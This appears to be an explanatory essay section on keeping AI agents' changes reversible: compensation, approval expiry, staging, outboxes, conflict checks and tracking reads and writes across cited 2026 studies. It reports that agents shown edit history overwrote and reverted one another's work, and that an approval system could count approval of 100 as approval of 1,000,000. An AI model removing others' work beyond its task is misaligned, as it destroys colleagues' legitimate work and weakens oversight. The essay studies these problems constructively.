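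Zhu, Chen and colleagues point out in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) that checking the account may not show whether the credit went through. The service might report no credit because the first request is still in progress, or because its records take time to update. Some services accept an idempotency key, an identifier that lets them recognise a repeated request and ignore it. Retrying with the same key is then safe until the key expires.

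A compensation can leave the same uncertainty. The credit in this example was itself a compensation, and an attempt to cancel it could also time out.

Zhu and colleagues' system keeps a list of every situation consistent with the evidence so far. It blocks any action that would break a rule in even one of these situations, however unlikely. For example, it blocks a retry that might issue a second credit. A planning program then compares the permitted options, such as waiting, checking again, continuing with other parts of the task or asking a person to take over.

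They then tested whether the planner's advice helped language models in simulated tasks, using 58 matched pairs of runs. Models received the same evidence in both runs of a pair, but a recommended next step in only one. The evidence could confirm that the task was completed in 30 runs with a recommendation and 9 without. The system blocked unsafe actions in both groups, so the comparison shows how much work the models could finish, not how safe they were.

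This gain may not require elaborate planning. When programs chose the actions without a language model, the planner and three simpler methods each completed 28 of 37 cases. Zhu and colleagues did not test whether advice from a simpler method would have helped the language models just as much. They also gave the planner a list of the ways each service might behave, including possible delays. A real company may not have such a list for an outside supplier.

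Even with advice, 28 of the 58 runs ended without a confirmed completion. For some tasks this may be the right result, because the service gives the agent no reliable way to find out what happened. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), a system for running agents, likewise records such an action as "unknown" after a crash and does not blindly repeat it.

### Is compensation good enough in practice?

Organisations routinely correct mistakes by compensating for them. Shops give refunds, accountants post correcting entries and airlines rebook passengers. These remedies don't restore the state that would have existed without the mistake, but customers mostly accept them. Compensation may therefore be enough for an agent's mistakes too.

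Compensation is enough for many mistakes. If the manager catches the wrong discount before any customer signs, 40 corrected quotes and an apology will probably do. Exact undo would be better, but customers will still remember the first quote, so compensation has to be judged against the other available options. The company can also choose not to compensate. Honouring 12 contracts at $8,000 may cost less than reopening them and losing the customers' trust.

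Organisations rely on compensation, but that doesn't show that it repairs all the harm. People complain only about the errors they notice. The customer who was refused three seats has no reason to know that the flight was full only because of a booking that someone later cancelled, so she won't ask for compensation. A record of complaints and refunds would therefore make the correction look more complete than it was.

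Everyday corrections also depend on someone finding the affected people and reaching an agreement with them. A manager can telephone 12 customers in a day or two. If an agent had sent 4,000 quotes overnight and the same share of customers had signed, the manager would have 1,200 contracts to discuss. Automatic compensating steps would be faster, but they can't supply a customer's consent. They can also repeat the original error on a larger scale if the agent has misunderstood which contracts were wrong.

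Money is a good remedy when the harm was financial and the company can estimate it. It is a poor remedy if the agent sent a customer's confidential prices to a competitor, because the competitor has already seen them. The company can still pay the customer and ask the competitor to delete the file.

Compensation is therefore often good enough for the discount rule, if the company can trace the quotes and few contracts have been signed. The system should still report the result accurately, with a message such as "Discount restored; 28 quotes corrected; 12 contracts still at 20%", so that the manager knows what she has left to decide. "Change undone" would be misleading because it is true only of the pricing rule.

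## How can shared work be arranged so that one actor's changes stay removable?

A change is easiest to remove before anyone has built on it, because undoing it then doesn't affect anyone else's work. How long it stays easy to remove depends on how soon others use the change and how much of their use the system can prevent or record.

### How long a change stays easy to remove

Suppose that dependent changes arrive independently of one another, at an average rate of *r* per hour. The chance that none has arrived after *t* hours is:

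e^(−*rt*)

To see why, we can divide the *t* hours into *n* short intervals. The chance of a dependent change in each interval is about *rt*/*n*, so the chance of having none at all is about (1 − *rt*/*n*)^*n*, which approaches e^(−*rt*) as the intervals get shorter.

| Dependent changes per hour | None after 1 hour | None after 8 hours | None after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 92% | 79% |
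| 0.1 | 90% | 45% | 9% |
| 1 | 37% | 0.03% | Almost 0% |

The table's rates are assumptions chosen for illustration. A rate of 1 per hour can come from ten agents that each build on the change once every ten hours on average.

Dependent changes often arrive in groups, because people work in bursts and one person's use of a change may prompt others to use it. At an average of one dependent change an hour, the chance of having none after eight hours is 0.03% if they arrive independently, but 14% if they arrive in groups of four, with one group every four hours on average. Scheduled work can also make many arrive at once. If a program reads the pricing rules at 2 a.m. every night, a new rule may have no dependents at 1:59 and thousands a few minutes later.

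The rate is usually uncertain, and averaging the possible rates gives the wrong answer. If rates of 0.1 and 1 are equally likely, the chance of no dependent change after eight hours is about 22%, the average of the two figures in the table. Using the average rate of 0.55 in the formula gives only 1%.

When an agent asks a person to approve a change and describes it as reversible, the description may be true at the time but false by the time anyone needs to undo the change. A more useful estimate would be "Until 5 p.m., a single revert will remove this change, assuming that only the billing team uses the function." The person approving the change can then check both the time limit and the assumption about who will build on it.

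Some systems already put conditions of this kind on approvals. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes EffectMatch, which ties each approval to the current state of the task, the version of the plan and an expiry time, and lets the agent use it only once. If a manager approves payment of an invoice and someone then blocks the supplier, the approval is no longer valid. EffectMatch doesn't check whether anyone could undo the action, but a similar check could cancel a reversibility estimate when a second team starts using the function.

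The estimate also has to apply to one exact change. *Janus* (Arslan, 2026) describes a record-keeping system for agents that can make payments. While designing an experiment, Arslan discovered that the system could count a person's approval of one proposal as approval of another, so that an approval of 100 became an approval of 1,000,000.

### Separate branches

Other people and agents don't work from a private branch, so the rate of dependent changes there is close to zero. Ann can remove an agent's change by deleting the branch. But any conflict between the agent's work and everyone else's stays hidden until the merge.

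*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how well separately written changes combine. Its benchmark, ParallACT, has 155 pairs of programming tasks. The two tasks in each pair could come from different developers who don't know about each other.

In 85 pairs, the tasks are contradictory, which means they call for incompatible edits to the same code, although a careful programmer could satisfy both tasks. In one pair, one agent has to rewrite a function that checks whether a name is valid, and the other has to add an option to it. The other 70 pairs are complementary, which means the two pieces of code have to agree on something, such as a name or the format of a list.

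In the parallel setting, both agents started from the same code and worked on separate copies. The researchers then tried three ways of combining the copies: applying both sets of edits, running a Git merge, and using a language model to resolve any conflicts. They counted a success if any of the three passed the tests. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.8 on 85 of the pairs.

| Arrangement | Contradictory tasks | Complementary tasks |
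|---|---|---|
| One agent does both tasks | 62% | 86% |
| One agent works after the other on the same files | 54% | 77% |
| Separate copies, neither agent knows of the other | 16% | 57% |
| Separate copies, each agent knows of the other | 26% | 60% |
| Separate copies, with the most successful message system | 32% | 77% |

Six combinations of agent software and open-weight models showed the same pattern. On average, their success on contradictory tasks fell from 60% with one agent to 19% with two agents on separate copies.

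The agents usually wrote working code. In 58% of the failures on contradictory tasks, each agent's half passed its own tests, but no combination of the two passed both sets of tests. Nearly all of these failures produced a Git conflict, so a team would have noticed the problem. Failures on complementary tasks were more likely to go unnoticed, because 53% of them merged cleanly and then broke over a mismatched name or data format, like the sales report that broke after a clean revert.

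Messages helped less than they might have because agents didn't read them in time. They never opened about a third of the messages and read fewer than a quarter before making their first edit.

Mediratta and colleagues chose pairs that require coordination, so their results show what happens when branches conflict but not how often they do in ordinary projects.

### Staging changes for review

Staging also keeps a change away from others, but its purpose is to let someone inspect the exact result before accepting it. *StagedWorkspace* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) extends this practice from code to spreadsheets, slides, PDFs and other office files. The system keeps the accepted files alongside a journal of proposed changes. A reviewer can see which spreadsheet cells or presentation slides changed, then accept the changes or roll them back.

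The system also warns agents about outdated information. It extracts the text of large files into a separate index to make them searchable. If an agent changes a cell in budget.xlsx, the index briefly holds the old value, so the system marks that entry as stale until it has processed the new file. This reduces the risk that an agent will build on a value that someone has already replaced.

In a comparison on 57 file-editing tasks, agents scored higher when they could inspect their own changes before submitting them. This suggests that review helps an agent correct its work, but the comparison doesn't measure how well staging protects other people from a bad change. Staging also works only if someone finds the mistake before accepting the files, because others can build on them after that.

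Staging is most valuable for effects outside the system, because once they happen, compensation may be the only remedy. *Cordon* (2026) describes an outbox that holds an agent's external actions, such as e-mails, until the system has checked the whole task and obtained any necessary approval. If the check fails, the system cancels the actions still waiting. It can accept the agent's changes to local files separately, so a team can keep a file without sending an e-mail.

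*Atomix* (2026) gives each task a place in a sequence and tracks progress separately for every resource, such as a mailbox or a database table. A task's effects on a resource become final only when no earlier task can still affect that resource. According to Arslan, Atomix also holds irreversible effects until the task commits.

In the discount example, an outbox could have held the 40 quotes until the manager reviewed them. If she had noticed the 20% discount, she could have cancelled the e-mails, and no customer would have signed. Holding each quote for an hour without a review would only have delayed the problem, because the company took a week to discover the mistake.

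Reviewers can also approve the wrong thing if the summary they see is wrong. Arslan notes that if a model reads a request for 40,000 as 4,000, every later check will use the smaller amount. In stress tests on loan applications, Janus blocked every loan whose stated amount exceeded the limit but still paid seven whose stated amounts were lower than the applicants had requested. An outbox also can't hold every kind of effect, because some tools act as soon as the agent calls them.

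### Checking for conflicts when an agent saves

Agents can instead share one set of files and check for conflicts each time one of them saves. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built such a system, called STORM, in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*. It gives every file a version number and records which version each agent has read. An agent can save a file only if nobody has changed that file, or any other file the agent has read, since the agent read it.

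Suppose Bob's agent reads billing.py while the parameter is still called `tax` and starts writing the sales report. Another agent then renames the parameter to `tax_rate`. When Bob's agent tries to save the report, STORM rejects it and lists billing.py as out of date. The agent can read the new version and correct its call before anyone runs the report.

Agents in STORM also leave a short comment above each block they write, giving their name and the block's purpose. They are instructed to preserve one another's blocks unless their own task requires a change.

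Liu and colleagues tested STORM on 16 Python projects from which the benchmark's creators had removed the working code. A manager agent divided the work among as many as four others. In the alternative arrangement, each agent had its own Git worktree, a separate working folder for its branch. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the results were:

| Arrangement | Average pass rate per project | Share of all tests passed |
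|---|---|---|
| One agent | 66.4% | 20.7% |
| Separate worktrees | 63.8% | 24.6% |
| STORM without purpose comments | 70.9% | 26.6% |
| STORM with purpose comments | 82.5% | 46.2% |

The comments account for much of the improvement. Without them, STORM passed only slightly more tests than separate worktrees did. An agent learns from the checks that a file has changed, and from the comments what the other agent was trying to do. This comparison used one model, and the overall share of tests passed depends mostly on a few large projects.

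STORM also beat separate worktrees with the other two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro. But a single agent averaged slightly higher per project than STORM with both models, so sharing the work was not always worthwhile.

The checks cover saves made with the file editor, but a shell command can change a file without passing through them. They also produce false alarms when two agents edit unrelated functions in the same file. In nearly all the failed runs, agents had changed files outside their assigned task or several tasks had changed the same file. Each save was based on current files, but the results didn't always work together.

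STORM's shared workspace can make a change harder to remove later because other agents can read an edit immediately, before the manager has reviewed it. If the manager then rejects the edit, someone may already have built on it. If Ann reverts the rename while Bob's agent is still writing the report, STORM will stop the agent from saving the report with the wrong name. But if the agent has already saved it, STORM gives no warning because there is no later save to check.

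### Does edit history protect earlier work?

Mediratta and colleagues also had agents take turns on the same files, with either one turn or two turns each. Sometimes an agent saw only the current files, and sometimes it also saw the history of the other agent's edits. The researchers expected the history to help agents preserve each other's work. They used three measures:

- **Survival** is the share of the lines added by the first agent that are still in the final version.
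- **An overwrite** is a handover in which the next agent removes at least half of the lines that the previous agent has just added.
- **A redo** occurs when one agent removes at least three of the other's lines and the other restores them on its next turn.

On complementary tasks, 95% of the first agent's lines survived, and agents overwrote the previous work in 5% of handovers. On contradictory tasks, 79% of the lines survived, and agents overwrote the previous work in 23% of handovers. Overwriting mostly harmed the first agent, whose task passed the tests in 37% of runs with an overwrite and 73% of runs without one. The second agent's success rate was about the same either way.

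Giving agents access to the edit history raised overwrites from 15% to 30% of handovers, and redos from 15% to 39% of the runs with two turns each. The agents' transcripts suggest this happened because an agent that saw another's edits often compared them with its own task and replaced them as if they were failed attempts at it. Without the history, agents sometimes treated the same code as existing behaviour and extended it.

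Access to the Git history also made reversals easier. Agents used Git's checkout or revert commands in 31% of redos when they had the history and in 7% when they didn't. Ann can use these commands to remove an agent's change, but two agents can also use them to keep removing each other's changes.

The extra overwriting had little effect on the success rate. With one turn each and Claude Opus 4.8, the share of contradictory pairs that passed both sets of tests fell from 54% without history to 50% with it, and the rate for complementary pairs stayed at 77%. The measures of overwriting compare exact lines of text, so renaming a variable counts as removing the old line, and a line that other edits have made useless can still count as surviving.

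The contrast with STORM's comments suggests that agents need to know the purpose of a change as well as its author. But the two studies used different tasks and instructions, so they don't show whether adding comments about purpose to the history would have prevented the overwrites.

### Tracking what each agent reads and writes

Even a complete edit history doesn't show which later work relied on a change. Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2027), in *Tracking State Footprints*, propose recording each task's footprint, meaning everything it reads and writes, including files, databases, outside services and the information in the agent's own context.

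A change to Django, a widely used framework for building websites, illustrates the need for this. Its `Signal` component used to accept an argument named `providing_args`. The team wants to remove the argument and divides the work into four tasks. T0 changes `Signal` itself. T1, T2 and T3 then run at the same time, each updating a different part of Django that uses the component.

Under the plan, T1, T2 and T3 should change different files, but T1 and T2 edit the same test file. Merging the two versions hides one task's test setup. That task's tests still pass, but they now run with the wrong setup or skip part of what they should check. Mraz and colleagues call this a write-after-write violation, because one write silently replaced another.

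T0 also deletes a stored attribute called `providing_args`. Nobody expected other code to need it, but T2 reads it in a debugging section. T2 runs after T0, as planned, but the plan doesn't record what T2 needs from T0. Every task reports success, and the error appears only when the final tests reach the debugging code. Mraz and colleagues call this a read-after-write violation.

A footprint would expose both problems by listing the shared test file among the writes of T1 and T2, and the deleted attribute among the writes of T0 and the reads of T2. The system could then warn the agents before the merge.

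Mraz and colleagues tested different ways of scheduling agents on four coding tasks. On the Django task, running everything in sequence worked. Running tasks in parallel in the planned order took about 40% less time but produced conflicts. The researchers then returned the failed plan to the planning model, which found the missing dependencies. The repaired plan succeeded and was 1.23 times as fast as running everything in sequence. On two of the other tasks, every plan was faulty because the models had misjudged where the problem was, so better scheduling couldn't help.

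These tests support recording dependencies, but Mraz and colleagues had not built the full tracking system. They propose reversing only the chosen task's writes and the tasks that read them. This cascading undo can also discard good work, so they suggest letting agents revise the affected decisions instead of rolling them back.

The level of detail at which the system records reads also matters. If it records them by file, an agent that opened billing.py to check a date would count as depending on every change to that file. Recording them by function would give fewer false warnings but require more work. Mraz and colleagues leave open which level is best.

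### When is isolation worth the delay?

A private branch keeps a change removable by stopping others from using it, even if the change is good. In one of Mediratta and colleagues' complementary pairs, one agent had to make a program recognise a type of network switch, and the other had to use that result to identify the switch's software. When the agents didn't know about each other, the second wrote its own code to recognise the switch. The two versions conflicted, and no method of combining them passed the test. The combined code worked when the agents knew about each other.

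The arrangement that produces the best joint result can also make one actor's changes the hardest to undo. In the pair that involved checking names, Claude Opus 4.8 failed whenever the agents worked on separate copies but succeeded when one worked after the other. The second agent built its option into the function that the first had rewritten. Removing only the rewrite later would probably cause a Git conflict, and someone would have to rebuild the option on top of the old function.

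Isolation hurts performance more when the tasks are closely connected. Liu and colleagues grouped their projects by an estimate of how much the files relied on one another. In the least connected group, STORM's average pass rate was 97.7%, compared with 82.1% for separate worktrees. In the most connected group, it was 70.9%, compared with 36.3%. Isolation can be the better choice, however. On one task from a second benchmark, in which agents had to reproduce the code for a research paper, worktrees scored 98.2 and STORM 72.8. Liu and colleagues attribute such results to tasks that divide neatly into separate files.

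*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) recommends choosing the arrangement to suit the work. Agents with unrelated tasks get separate resources and run in parallel. Agents trying rival solutions work in complete isolation, and the system keeps only the best result. Agents building one thing together use separate branches but regularly exchange intermediate results. Sun and colleagues report a 10.6% improvement over leading agents for their whole system, so it isn't clear how much the choice of arrangement contributed.

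Sharing changes at regular intervals is a reasonable compromise for shared work. If a team's tests and reviews usually find a mistake within two hours, keeping a change private for that long prevents most of the avoidable cases where colleagues build on bad work. Waiting another week would catch few additional mistakes, and colleagues would go without a useful change and might write their own version of it.

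It makes sense to share internal work early, with a record of who used it, but to hold e-mails, payments and other outside effects until someone has checked them, because a team may be unable to take them back. However, a supplier may not keep a tentative order open for days, and Mraz and colleagues ask how a service can cancel expired requests without interrupting legitimate work that takes a long time.

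### What a log cannot capture

A system can record every file an agent opens and every message it receives, though it can't observe everything the agent concludes from them. If a change is withdrawn, the system can use these records to find the agents that read it and restart them without it in their contexts.

Discarding a draft doesn't undo its effect on people who have already read it. Suppose Ann writes a proposal to close the company's Leeds office and keeps it in a staging area for review. Bob reads it and decides not to offer a job to a candidate in Leeds. Ann then finds an error in her figures and discards the proposal. Every measure in this section would count the proposal as fully removed, because nobody accepted it and no file in the shared workspace depends on it, but the candidate still has no job offer.

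A log may record that Bob opened the proposal, but it won't record the offer he didn't make, because no operation took place. Staging can't prevent this either, since a reviewer has to read a draft to review it. Ann can use the log to tell Bob and the other readers that she has withdrawn the proposal and why. Bob can then reverse his decision only if he remembers that the proposal influenced it and the candidate is still available.
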